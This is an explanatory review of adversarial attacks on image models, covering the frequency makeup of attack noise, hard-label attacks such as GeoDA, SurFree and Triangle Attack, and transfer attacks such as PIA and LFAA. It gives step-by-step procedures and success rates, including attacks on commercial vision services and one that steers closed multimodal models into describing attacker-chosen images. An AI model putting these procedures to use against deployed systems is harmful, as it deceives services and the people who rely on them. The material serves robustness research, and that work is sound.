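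Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks might be more robust if they relied on a narrower frequency band, closer to the human one. Their data give this mixed support, since the adversarially trained networks with wider bands resisted PGD better. A later experiment tested the idea directly.

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) used PGD to attack convolutional networks trained to make their internal representations more like recorded human brain activity. They then measured the share of the noise in each frequency band. The share between 28 and 56 cycles rose with the network's robustness, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The share below 3.5 cycles also rose with robustness, while the share between 56 and 112 cycles fell.

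Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same robustness by changing only the frequencies a network uses. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside a chosen frequency band. Since phase determines where edges fall, only the chosen band still showed the object clearly. Training networks to use the human band did not make them more robust and sometimes made them less so. Training them to use low frequencies helped modestly, even though it changed their frequency use far more than the brain data had. The frequencies a network uses therefore seem to explain only a small part of its robustness.

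In all these networks, including the standard one, the noise had more total power at high frequencies. This doesn't necessarily mean the networks are more sensitive to high frequencies. An image has about four times as many different waves between 56 and 112 cycles as between 28 and 56, so even noise spread equally across all waves would have more total power in the higher band.

### Norm and architecture

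The choice of norm seems to matter less than the dataset or the training. The sign step under an L-infinity budget adds higher frequencies to the perturbation, but Maiya and colleagues found similar differences between datasets when they used L2 attacks, and Shao and colleagues found similar spectra under both norms.

The evidence is less consistent on whether architecture matters. Maiya and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, as in ResNet-18. But Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) report in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to depend on its architecture, as well as on the dataset and training method. They measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the image, which shows how much a small change in each wave affects the output.

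Subramanian and colleagues found a narrow band for the vision transformer they tested, which supports the same conclusion, but this is weak evidence about attacks because they used random noise. The band-by-band attacks described here all targeted convolutional networks, so their ranking of frequencies may not hold for vision transformers or large pretrained encoders such as DINOv2.

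## How do attacks that see only the predicted label find the decision boundary?

An attacker who sees only the predicted label, without any scores, can locate the decision boundary by finding two images that lie close together and get different labels. Researchers call these attacks decision-based or hard-label attacks. The label is constant on either side of the boundary, so PGD has no gradient to use. The attacker wants the misclassified image nearest to the original, usually in L2 norm, and must find it with few queries because commercial services charge for them and may limit them.

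The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, was one of the first attacks to use only the predicted label. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) describes it as starting from an image with so much noise that the classifier gets it wrong, then walking along the boundary while reducing the noise. Each step combines a small random move with a small move towards the original image, and the attacker keeps the result only if the classifier still gets it wrong. The attack works but needs many queries, partly because the attacker learns from a rejected step only that another is needed.

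### Estimating the normal from labels

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, use both kinds of answer. Their attack treats the boundary near the image as flat and estimates its normal, the direction at a right angle to it:

1. Add random noise to the original x until the label changes. Then bisect between the two images, always keeping the half whose ends have different labels, to find a point x_B on the boundary. Ten queries narrow the gap to a thousandth of its length.
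2. Add N small random probes η₁, η₂, … to x_B, one at a time, and query each result. The probes come from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Average the probes with signs, w = (1/N) Σ ρᵢηᵢ, where ρᵢ is +1 if the classifier gets the probed image wrong and −1 if it gets it right.
4. Return to x and move in the direction w until the label changes.

The earlier example of a linear classifier, with the score 3u + 4v − 5, shows the effect. The original point (3, 4) lies 4 units from the boundary. Suppose random noise leads to (3, −4), which gets the other label. Bisection then finds the boundary point (3, −1), which is 5 units from the original. Four probes around it give:

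| Probe | Label | Signed probe |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Right | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Right | (0, −1) |
| (1, 1) | Right | (−1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | Wrong | (1, −1) |

The signed probes add up to (−1, −3), while the true shortest direction is (−3, −4). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.95. For any flat boundary, the distance along an estimated direction is the shortest distance divided by this cosine, so moving from (3, 4) along the estimate reaches the boundary after 4/0.95 = 4.2 units, down from 5.

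The average points towards the normal because the sign gives every probe's component across the boundary the same direction, while the components along the boundary are random and tend to cancel.

The length of the probes matters too. Bisection stops slightly on the misclassified side, so very short probes never cross back to the correctly classified side. Very long probes ruin the image, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. In both cases every sign is the same and the average is noise. Rahmati and colleagues choose a length that makes correct and incorrect labels about equally common.

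### What 1,000 probes are worth

An image has far more dimensions than the two in the example, and the errors in all of them add up. Take probes whose components each have a standard deviation of 1. After the sign correction, the component across the boundary averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. In each of the other d − 1 directions, the average of N random values has a standard deviation of 1/√N, so the errors together have a length of about √(d/N). The cosine between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

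0.80 / √(0.64 + d/N).

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. With 1,000 probes, the errors have a length of 12.3 and the signal 0.80, so the cosine is 0.065. The attacker then reaches a flat boundary at about 15 times the shortest distance. This is poor, but much better than a random direction, which would typically reach it at about 388 times the shortest distance, the square root of the number of dimensions.

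The attacker can improve the estimate by drawing the probes from low frequencies only. Keeping the lowest eighth of the DCT frequencies along each side leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 dimensions. The same 1,000 probes then give a cosine of 0.46, and the distance falls to 2.2 times the shortest. The attacker would need 64,000 unrestricted probes to reach the same cosine.

### When the normal has high frequencies

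The cosine of 0.46 holds only if the normal lies entirely within the low frequencies. Suppose the normal has length 1 and its low-frequency part has length s. Low-frequency probes can estimate only that part, so the estimate's cosine with the full normal is 0.46 × s.

If the 2,352 dimensions were chosen at random, s would be about √(2,352/150,528), or one eighth. Fawzi and colleagues report the same relation for trained networks, where the smallest noise within a random m-dimensional subspace is longer than the best noise by a factor of roughly √(d/m), which is 8 here. With s at one eighth, the cosine would be 0.058, slightly worse than the 0.065 from unrestricted probes. A smaller search space therefore helps only if it contains more of the normal than a random one would.

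With 1,000 probes, however, the restriction helps once s exceeds 0.14, which means that the low frequencies hold 2% of the normal's squared length. This threshold is low, since a random subspace of the same size would hold 1.6%. ImageNet networks are especially sensitive to low frequencies, so their normals probably exceed it easily.

Low-frequency probes are less precise than unrestricted ones when the query budget is large. If s is 0.5, they can never bring the noise below twice the shortest length, however many queries the attacker makes. At 1,000 probes they still do much better than unrestricted probes, with a cosine of 0.23, and unrestricted probes become better only at about 74,000.

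Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off for their attack, qFool, which uses the same signed average. On ImageNet training images, the best search spaces had between 70 × 70 and 90 × 90 frequencies, and they chose 75 × 75. If each colour channel has its own coefficients, that space has about seven times as many dimensions as the one in the example, and the estimate from 1,000 probes would have a cosine of only 0.19 with the part of the normal inside it. The lowest 28 × 28 frequencies therefore probably leave out a useful part of the normal, although a larger space also suits an attack that makes more queries.

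Guo, Frank and Weinberger's *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) restricts the Boundary Attack's random steps to low frequencies. GeoDA can also use a surrogate network, by pointing more of its probes along the normal to the surrogate's decision boundary.

### Why one estimate is not enough

A real network's decision boundary is nearly flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few. The network doesn't have to be close to linear for this, because its scores can vary in complicated ways on both sides of a flat boundary. Random probes seldom point along the sharply curved directions, which helps the attack estimate the boundary's normal. But the first boundary point it finds may be far from the original image, and the normal there can differ from the normal at the boundary point nearest the image.

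GeoDA therefore repeats the estimate from each new, closer boundary point. Rahmati and colleagues prove that this converges on the smallest noise if the estimates are exact and the boundary's radius of curvature is larger than the shortest distance to it. Each round multiplies the excess distance by a factor λ below 1, so a single round would leave some excess even with unlimited probes.

When the number of queries is limited, early rounds should get fewer probes, because later rounds shrink the errors made in earlier ones. The total error is roughly proportional to Σ λ^(−i)/√Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of probes in round i. For a fixed total number of probes, this sum is smallest when Nᵢ is proportional to λ^(−2i/3). Rahmati and colleagues set λ to 0.6 after trying several values on ten images, so each round gets 41% more probes than the one before. With 5,000 queries over ten rounds, the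 first round gets 70 probes and the last gets about 1,500.

qFool usually needs only two to four rounds. It keeps adding probes within a round as long as they shorten the noise enough, then moves on. The probes within a round don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send them all at once, which a random walk does not allow.

The table gives the median L2 norms of the perturbations that Rahmati and colleagues reported for 350 images and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. HopSkipJump is a successor to the Boundary Attack that estimates the normal to the decision boundary at each step.

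| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.9 | 24.7 | 5.1 |
| qFool | 16.1 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.6 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| GeoDA, all frequencies | 11.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| GeoDA, low frequencies | 8.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Noise with a norm of 8.2, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about five brightness levels, and noise with a norm of 1.0 changes it by less than one. The low-frequency restriction reduces the noise's norm by 31% at 1,000 queries, 25% at 5,000 and 5% at 20,000. This decline is consistent with the calculation above when part of the normal lies at higher frequencies. Visibility may fall by less than the norm does, since low-frequency noise is easier to notice.

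For an L-infinity budget, GeoDA changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry in its estimate of the boundary's normal. With 1,000 queries, the median change was 0.053 when GeoDA used all frequencies and 0.022 when it used only low ones. Only the low-frequency median is within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

Liu and colleagues tested their qFool attack on three networks, with about 10,000 queries on 50 images. Converted from mean squared error to L2 norm, qFool's median noise was 1.3 for VGG-19, 3.9 for ResNet-50 and 8.2 for Inception v3. The Boundary Attack's medians on the same networks were 8.3, 13.2 and 21.9. Restricting qFool to low frequencies cut the norm by 37% on ResNet-50 but only 15% on Inception v3.

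All of these attacks need much larger perturbations than white-box ones. DeepFool's perturbation norm appears to be 0.16, about a sixth of GeoDA's best result after 20,000 queries. Rahmati and colleagues list it as 0.026, but this appears to be the squared norm, because it equals Liu and colleagues' mean squared error multiplied by the number of pixel values.

### Searching along a circle

SurFree, which Maho, Furon and Le Merrer published in 2021, assumes a flat boundary but never estimates its normal. In any plane through the original image and the current boundary point, it uses the circle whose diameter joins the two. Lines from any other point on the circle to the ends of the diameter meet at a right angle. The shortest path from the original image to a flat boundary also meets the boundary at a right angle, so the boundary point in that plane nearest to the original image lies on the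 circle.

Let u be the direction from the original to the current boundary point, δ the distance between them, and v a random direction perpendicular to u. The points on the circle are at a distance of

δ · cos θ in the direction u cos θ + v sin θ.

SurFree uses bisection to search for the largest angle θ that still gives a wrong label, then repeats the search with a new direction v. If the distance δ from the original image is 10 and the search ends at 30°, the new distance is about 8.7.

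On a flat boundary, each new SurFree direction adds 1/d on average to the squared cosine between u and the normal. A GeoDA probe adds about 0.64/d while the number of probes is far below d. One SurFree direction thus adds as much as about 1.6 GeoDA probes, but its bisection takes several queries. By this calculation SurFree should be slower, yet *Back in Black*, a survey of black-box attacks (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), reports that SurFree's noise shrinks faster than GeoDA's over the first 750 queries. This is probably because SurFree can improve the image after every direction, whereas GeoDA has to finish a batch of probes before it moves, and it discards the estimates from earlier rounds.

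Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, describe the same step as a triangle formed by the original, the current misclassified image and the next one. With an angle β at the original and α at the next image, the law of sines gives

δ_new = δ · sin(α + β) / sin α.

The noise gets shorter if β + 2α is more than 180°. At α = 90° the formula becomes δ · cos β, which describes SurFree's circle. Triangle Attack varies α between about 84° and 96°, raising it after a success and lowering it after a failure. With β at 30°, the noise shrinks to 92% of its length at the lowest α and to 82% at the highest, but at the highest α the classifier is also more likely to label the new image correctly again.

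The attack also moves to another plane after only a short search for β, starting from the last misclassified image without first bringing it exactly to the boundary. When Wang and colleagues added bisection steps to bring each image to the boundary, the success rate fell because the extra queries left fewer for new planes.

Triangle Attack builds its triangles from DCT coefficients and draws random directions from the lowest 10% of frequencies. The DCT preserves lengths, so the triangles have the same shape and size in pixel space. Even so, when the attack was limited to 1,000 queries and very small noise, it succeeded on 3.0% of images with directions drawn in pixel space, 25.5% with all frequencies and 51.5% with low frequencies. Pixel space probably did worse than all frequencies because each random direction has only three nonzero coordinates. Changing three pixel values hardly affects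 a network, whereas changing three DCT coefficients alters waves that span the whole image.

CGBA, a 2023 attack designed for curved boundaries, combines the circle with an estimated normal. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes what appears to be this method as a search along a semicircular path in a two-dimensional plane. The semicircle runs from the current misclassified image to the original, so the label must change somewhere along it, whatever the boundary's shape. GeoDA's straight line can miss a boundary that curves away from it. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current image is, so the new noise is always shorter.

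### How few queries are enough?

With 1,000 queries, these attacks can fool older convolutional networks on most images by adding moderate noise. Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on 200 ImageNet images and counted an attack as successful if the root-mean-square change per value stayed below a threshold. They used thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01, or about 13 and 2.6 brightness levels.

| Attack, 1,000 queries | ResNet-18, 0.05 | ResNet-18, 0.01 | Inception v3, 0.05 | Inception v3, 0.01 |
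|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 51.0% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 4.0% |
| GeoDA | 90.0% | 30.5% | 61.5% | 23.5% |
| SurFree | 87.0% | 36.0% | 67.5% | 24.5% |
| Triangle Attack | 94.0% | 51.5% | 81.5% | 30.0% |

With 200 images, the differences between GeoDA and SurFree could be due to chance, but Triangle Attack's lead on ResNet-18 at 0.01 is too large for that.

The ranking changes with more queries. At a threshold of 0.01, Triangle Attack stalled at around 60% on ResNet-18, even with 10,000 queries. When Wang and colleagues switched to estimating the normal after the first 2,000 queries, the combined attack reached 95% at 7,000. The best of the other attacks reached 92% at 9,000. Quick geometric steps seem to suit the start of a search, when almost any direction helps, while careful estimates of the normal seem to suit the end.

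Wang and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Tencent Cloud, with 20 images. With 200 queries and the 0.01 threshold, Triangle Attack succeeded on eight images, SurFree on five and GeoDA on three. After 1,000 queries the counts were 13, 10 and 12, which are too close to rank the attacks on so few images. Liu and colleagues had earlier fooled Google Cloud Vision with 500 queries for a picture of a flag and 1,500 for one of a dog, but they report no success rate. Trying ten random rotations takes far fewer queries, though it changes the picture much more visibly.

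Mahmood and Rathbun explain why results from different papers seldom support a ranking. Papers differ in whether they cap the number of queries and whether they require the noise to stay within a set distance. Their survey lists 90% success for SurFree on a ResNet-18 within 500 queries, and 98.9% for RayS on Inception v3 after 748 queries on average. These figures don't show which attack is better, because the first uses the L2 norm and a fixed query cap, while the second uses the L-infinity norm and an average query count. They also object that the GeoDA and qFool papers report only a median distance, which doesn't give the share of images on which an attack succeeds within a given budget. A median does show that half the images need no more than that amount of noise.

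RayS searches only patterns that raise or lower every value by the same amount. It reverses the signs in one block of the pattern at a time, using progressively smaller blocks. After each change, one query checks whether the pattern still fools the classifier at the current noise level. RayS uses more queries to lower that level only if it does. On Inception v3, Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, succeeded on 99.7% of images with an average of 197 queries. If the two attacks had the same budget, RayS needed about four times as many queries without the scores.

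Recent papers mostly refine these methods. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes current attacks that use no surrogate as having the same two stages, finding a boundary point and then improving the direction. It proposes a more efficient way to choose that direction. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization* adds acceleration techniques to the second stage. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) still uses SurFree and RayS, along with ADBA, a newer attack that works with an approximate boundary. This suggests that the methods of 2020 and 2021 remain competitive, although it is only one paper's choice.

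*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, often up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. Both estimates can be right, because the number of queries depends on how small the noise must be and whether the attacker needs a particular wrong label.

Targeted attacks need more queries than untargeted ones. Random noise almost never produces a chosen label, so the attacker starts from a real picture of the target class. That picture is far from the original image, and the boundary is not flat over such a distance. The targeted version of qFool therefore repeats a small step: it estimates the normal to the boundary, moves slightly off the boundary, and searches for it again along the line to the original image. Changing the predicted label of a school bus image to one of three other classes took about 100,000 queries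 and left noise with an L2 norm of roughly 7 to 12, assuming a 224-pixel image.

The length of the final noise also depended on the starting picture. It varied by a factor of up to 1.5 across three photographs of golden retrievers, and starting closer to the bus did not reliably give a better result. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack that also sees only the top label, can use several pictures of the target class instead of one.

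## Why do these attacks carry over to models the attacker has never seen?

Adversarial noise carries over to an unseen model when it exploits something the model shares with the surrogate, the network the attacker used to build the noise. Much of what an ordinary attack exploits is specific to the surrogate. In *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked an Inception v3 network using PGD with momentum, in which each step also follows part of the earlier gradients. The noise fooled Inception v3 on all 1,000 test images but fooled five other ImageNet networks only 45% of the time on average.

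Forcing a chosen label on an unseen model is much harder. *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023) reports that the same kind of attack on a ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on 98.4% of images for that network and on at most 0.4% for five others. Researchers say such noise overfits the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data.

### Averaging over altered copies

The usual remedy is to compute the gradient on many altered copies of the image and follow the average. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, write the general form, which in the notation used so far is

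ḡ = (1/N) Σ ∇L( Tᵢ(x + δ), y ), summed over i from 1 to N.

Each Tᵢ is a random alteration, such as a rotation or a change in the image's frequency strengths. The attacker adds ḡ to the momentum, raises or lowers every pixel value by a fixed step depending on the sign of the result, and repeats with new random alterations.

The attacker uses the transformed copies only to compute the noise. The target model receives the original picture with bounded pixel noise added. The classification attacks described below all use an L-infinity limit of 16/255, twice the common 8/255.

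A simple calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is the sum of a part shared by all networks, equal to 0.2, and a part specific to the surrogate, which varies randomly around zero from copy to copy with a standard deviation of 1. With one copy, the sign of the gradient matches the sign of the shared part 58% of the time. Averaging over 20 copies reduces the standard deviation of the random part to 0.22 and raises the agreement to 81%.

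Averaging over altered copies of a picture removes only the surrogate's quirks that vary from copy to copy. Stronger alterations should therefore remove more quirks, until the copies become so distorted that the surrogate's gradient on them is of little use.

### Random frequency strengths

Long and colleagues alter the copies in the frequency domain. Each round of their attack has five steps:

1. Make 20 copies of the current image and add random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 16 brightness levels.
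2. Compute the DCT of each whole copy, one colour channel at a time.
3. Multiply every coefficient by its own random number between 0.5 and 1.5.
4. Transform back to pixels and compute the surrogate's gradient.
5. Average the 20 gradients, move each pixel value by 1.6 levels according to the sign, and clip the total change to 16 levels.

Ten rounds take 200 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for the plain attack.

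The row with a single edge, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, has five nonzero coefficients. Multiplying them, from the slowest wave to the fastest, by the random numbers 0.8, 1.2, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0 changes the row to 1.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.4. The brightness on each side is now uneven, but the edge is still in the middle.

The idea came from what Long and colleagues call a spectrum saliency map, the gradient of the loss with respect to the DCT coefficients:

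S = ∂L/∂D(x).

The map is the DCT of the pixel gradient and shows which frequencies would raise the loss fastest if changed. Averaged over many images, it looked clearly different for each of four networks. Long and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who varies the surrogate's map can imitate networks that rely on other frequencies. In their plots, the average map over the rescaled copies covers nearly all the frequencies that the other networks respond to, while the maps from two pixel-based alterations cover fewer.

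They also offer a proof that rescaling produces diverse maps. In it, the new map is (S + K) ⊙ M, where M holds the random multipliers, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and K is the change in the gradient from showing the network a different picture. This establishes that the map changes, as it would under almost any alteration, but not that it moves towards the target's map.

The attack does transfer much better. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the average success rate on the five other networks was 57% without momentum and 84% with it. The best rival, which disrupts features inside the surrogate, reached 78%. (The published averages are higher because they include the surrogate itself.)

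Long and colleagues then tested attacks against nine defences, including denoisers, JPEG compression and networks trained on adversarial examples from other models. An existing attack that resizes and shifts its copies of the image succeeded 39.0% of the time with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Adding the frequency step raised this to 74.7%. Also adding copies with rescaled brightness and using four surrogates at once raised it to 95.4%.

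### Changing the perspective

The geometric version alters the copies by moving their content. DeCoWA, short for deformation-constrained warping, appeared in 2024. It bends each copy locally but limits the deformation so that the content stays recognisable. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, instead change the whole picture as if the camera had moved in front of a flat photograph. Their attack, PIA, sends the pixel at (u, v) to

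u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)
v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1).

The denominator creates the perspective effect. If h₃₁ is 0.001 and the other entries match the identity matrix, points at u = 0, 100 and 200 map to 0, about 91 and about 167, so equal distances shrink towards one side, as in a photograph of a receding fence. Straight lines stay straight. If h₃₁ and h₃₂ are both zero, the transformation can only shift, rotate, scale and shear the image.

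PIA picks new positions for the four corners, each up to 30% of the image's width and height from where it started. Those eight coordinates determine the eight parameters. Four independent corners almost always produce a true perspective change; they form a parallelogram, which would leave out the perspective, about once in 70,000 tries. The attack therefore mixes four modes:

- In 40% of copies, all four corners move independently.
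- In 30%, three corners move independently and the fourth completes a parallelogram.
- In 20%, two opposite corners move and define a rectangle.
- In the remaining 10%, all corners move together, which is a plain shift.

Liang and colleagues used 20 copies per round and the same 1,000-image competition set as Long and colleagues. The table gives average success rates for noise built on a ResNet-50, excluding the ResNet-50 from the averages. The convolutional targets were DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and MobileNet-v2, and the transformers were ViT, LeViT, ConViT and PiT.

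| Attack | Alteration of each copy | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | None | 73% | 19% |
| DI | Random resizing and padding | 89% | 28% |
| DeCoWA | Constrained warp | 98% | 56% |
| BSR | Shuffled and slightly rotated blocks | 98% | 55% |
| SID | Resizing at several scales, with local blending | 99% | 65% |
| PIA | Perspective | 99% | 66% |
| PIA-Mix | Perspective or SID, at random | 99% | 72% |

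On the convolutional networks, the newer attacks have almost no room left to improve. On the transformers, PIA beats DeCoWA by 6 to 11 points, depending on which of four surrogates the attacker uses. It is barely ahead of SID, and ties with it when MobileNet-v2 is the surrogate. PIA is faster, though, taking 0.74 seconds per image compared with 1.22.

Large random shifts alone, without any change in perspective, account for about two-thirds of PIA's advantage over the plain attack. When Liang and colleagues allowed only shifts, the average success rate on the transformers rose from 19% to 50%. It reached 62% when all four corners moved independently and 66% with the mixture of modes. Using 20 unaltered copies instead of one wouldn't help the plain attack, since every copy would give the same gradient.

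A second table in the paper lists PIA with momentum, apparently the same attack, at only 33% on the transformers, which doesn't match the paper's other figures. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but it could come from running the attack with one copy per round instead of 20.

More flexible warps did worse in the paper's comparison. When attacks made on ResNet-50 were tested on ConViT, the success rate was 49% for perspective, 41% for transformations without perspective, 38% for a warp controlled by a 3 × 3 grid of points, and 23% for a warp that moves each pixel separately and then smooths the displacements. Liang and colleagues suggest that bending straight lines makes the gradients unreliable. But DeCoWA also bends the picture and reached 41% against ConViT, so a warp's design seems to matter as well as its flexibility.

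PIA-Mix's better transfer made little difference against an adversarially trained network, where it succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 41.0% for an older attack that alters blocks of the image. The gain was larger against a network behind a denoiser, where the success rate rose from 63.5% to 76.4%. These rates include images that the target misclassifies even without an attack, so the noise may be responsible for only part of the 43.5%.

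### Borrowing detail from other pictures

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs*, build the copies from two pictures. They keep the original's low frequencies and replace its high ones with those of a picture from another class:

T(x) = F⁻¹( F_low(x) + F_high(x′) ) + ξ.

F is the Fourier transform and ξ is random noise. A softer version blends the two sets of high frequencies instead of swapping them. Each round combines three other pictures with five brightness scales, which gives 15 gradients. The copy keeps all of the original's waves up to a cutoff of 100 cycles across the image, out of a possible 149 along one axis, so it looks much like the original with some fine texture from another picture.

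Qian and colleagues argue that each network learns its own way of associating high-frequency detail with labels, and that foreign detail stops the attack from exploiting that association. When attacks made on Inception v3 were tested on a ResNet-50, the plain momentum attack succeeded on 40.3% of images, the swap on 80.7% and the blend on 82.4%.

LFAA, Wang and colleagues' attack, also removes the original's fine detail, but it does so in the finished image, and it aims for a chosen label. The attacker trains a generator, a network that takes the picture x and the target label c and outputs a pattern G(x, c). The adversarial example is

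x′ = clip( G(x, c) + W ∗ x ),

where W ∗ x is a blurred version of the picture and the clipping keeps every pixel value within 16 levels of the original. Despite its name, Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack, LFAA doesn't confine the noise to low frequencies. The blur clears away the original's texture, and the generator adds texture that the surrogate associates with the target label, along with some low-frequency changes. Training takes 10,000 images and leaves the surrogate's weights fixed.

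Wang and colleagues first tried replacing the high-frequency detail in 1,000 photographs with that of a bull mastiff. Five networks misclassified 21% to 42% of the altered photographs, but labelled at most 6% "bull mastiff". An error rate of 21% is close to that of ordinary ImageNet networks on unaltered photographs, so the swap may have had little effect on some of the five. A trained generator did far better, and the table gives the average rates at which other networks output its chosen label.

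| Attack | From ResNet-50, four target labels | From DenseNet-121, 100 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack without a generator | 4% | 3% |
| C-GSP, a generator without LFAA's blur | 31% | 9% |
| LFAA | 47% | 22% |

LFAA averaged 44% success with DenseNet-121 and only four labels, so the larger set of labels halves its success rate. The surrogate also matters, since a generator trained on VGG-19 reached only 16% on other networks.

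### Shared frequencies or plain data augmentation?

These results have two competing explanations. One is that networks respond similarly to some frequencies and differently to others, so attacks transfer better when they target the frequencies with similar responses. The other is that the copies act as data augmentation. Varied copies keep a model from overfitting its training data, and here they would keep the noise from overfitting the surrogate, whether the copies differ in frequency strengths or in position.

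Long and colleagues' main evidence that frequencies matter is a test in which they removed the DCT and applied the same random multipliers directly to the pixels. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, average success fell by 15 points. This shows that the transform helps, but copies made with it also look more natural, which would make data augmentation work better too. Multipliers between 0.5 and 1.5 change an image by about 29% of its L2 norm in either case. On pixels, they can turn mid-grey into anything from dark to light grey regardless of the neighbouring pixels, which produces heavy speckle. When applied to DCT coefficients, the multipliers mostly alter the strong low-frequency components, so the picture changes in colour and shading.

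The same objection applies to their finding that one DCT over the whole image works better than transforming small blocks separately. Separate transforms give each block's average brightness its own multiplier, which breaks the picture into a patchwork.

Qian and colleagues' tests give their theory mixed support. As they expected, borrowed high frequencies helped most against ordinary networks, but random noise helped most against adversarially trained ones. In the softer version, success hardly depended on how much of the original's detail the attacker replaced. Replacing more of it should have helped if that detail were the main cause of overfitting.

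A third version of the frequency explanation is that the surrogate's peculiarities lie in the high frequencies of its gradient. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) use this idea to extend transfer attacks to multimodal models in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their noise, built on three open image encoders, makes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash describe a picture the attacker has chosen. Before each step, they multiply every DCT coefficient of the gradient by (1 − d)^p, where d runs from 0 for the constant wave to 1 for the highest-frequency wave.

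Weakening high frequencies in this way can be the same operation as averaging over shifted copies. Suppose that after the image shifts by one pixel, the surrogate's gradient still has almost the same value at each pixel position. To apply the gradient from a shifted copy to the original, the attacker moves it back by one pixel. Averaging the gradients for shifts of −1, 0 and 1, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, then has the same effect as the low-pass filter used against aliasing, which removes most of the high frequencies. An earlier attack called TI, for translation-invariant, uses this shortcut by blurring the gradient instead of shifting the image. If a blurred gradient transfers better, the reason could therefore be that high frequencies are peculiar to the surrogate or that the noise now still works when shifted.

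PIA's results favour data augmentation as the explanation, because PIA never edits frequencies directly and shifts alone produce most of its gain. Both PIA and Long and colleagues' frequency attack also work best with moderate alterations, as expected if augmentation needs copies that are varied but still readable. PIA's overall average peaks when the corners can move by up to 30% of the image and falls by about five points at 45%. The frequency attack peaks with multipliers between 0.5 and 1.5. However, this comparison is indirect, because Liang and colleagues did not run the frequency attack alongside PIA.

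The best evidence that particular frequencies matter comes from LFAA. It borrows its generator design from C-GSP, so the main difference between the two is the blur. With ResNet-50 as the source model, LFAA's average is 16 points higher. Augmentation doesn't explain the gap, because neither attack averages over altered copies. The gap also doesn't show that high frequencies are useless for transfer, since LFAA puts the target's texture in them.

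Liang and Pun tested transfer on segmentation, where the correct answer is a map with a label for every pixel. Across nine networks, including the surrogate, an attack without altered copies of the image reduced the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 66% to 32%. BSR, which shuffles blocks of the image in each copy, reduced it only to 40% when the label map stayed in place, but to 10% when Liang and Pun shuffled the map along with the image. The shuffled copies thus helped only when their labels were correct, which data augmentation in training also requires.

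## How can these attacks be compared fairly with standard pixel attacks?

Most of the transfer attacks in the last section add noise of at most 16/255, so their success rates can be compared directly. A rotation is measured in degrees, so to compare a 10° rotation with these attacks, a researcher first has to decide how much noise it is equivalent to. The answer depends on which property the two attacks should share. Researchers have tried to equalise the norm of the change, the volume of the allowed set, a computed score of visual similarity, and what people notice or recognise.

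### Equal norm

Most frequency-domain attacks add noise to the original image, so they can be compared fairly with standard pixel attacks under the same norm limit. For example, if a band-limited attack and ordinary PGD both stay within 8/255, they differ only in which noise patterns they search.

Rotations don't fit this rule, because moving a sharp edge by a pixel or two already changes some values by far more than 8/255.

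In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) found that several kinds of attack had very different L2 and L-infinity norms even when people judged them about equally visible. An L-infinity budget large enough to include them all would be too large for training a useful classifier.

Budgets are hard to match even between two kinds of pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues tested an L∞ budget of 8/255 alongside an L2 budget of 1. That L2 budget is twice the usual one, but noise within the L∞ budget can still have a larger L2 norm.

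### Equal volume

Kouni and colleagues compared their frequency-based attack with L-infinity noise by giving both attackers a set of allowed noise with the same volume. The frequency-based attack's set limits how strongly the noise may contain certain Gabor patterns, which are waves that fade out away from a centre, rather than how much the pixels may change.

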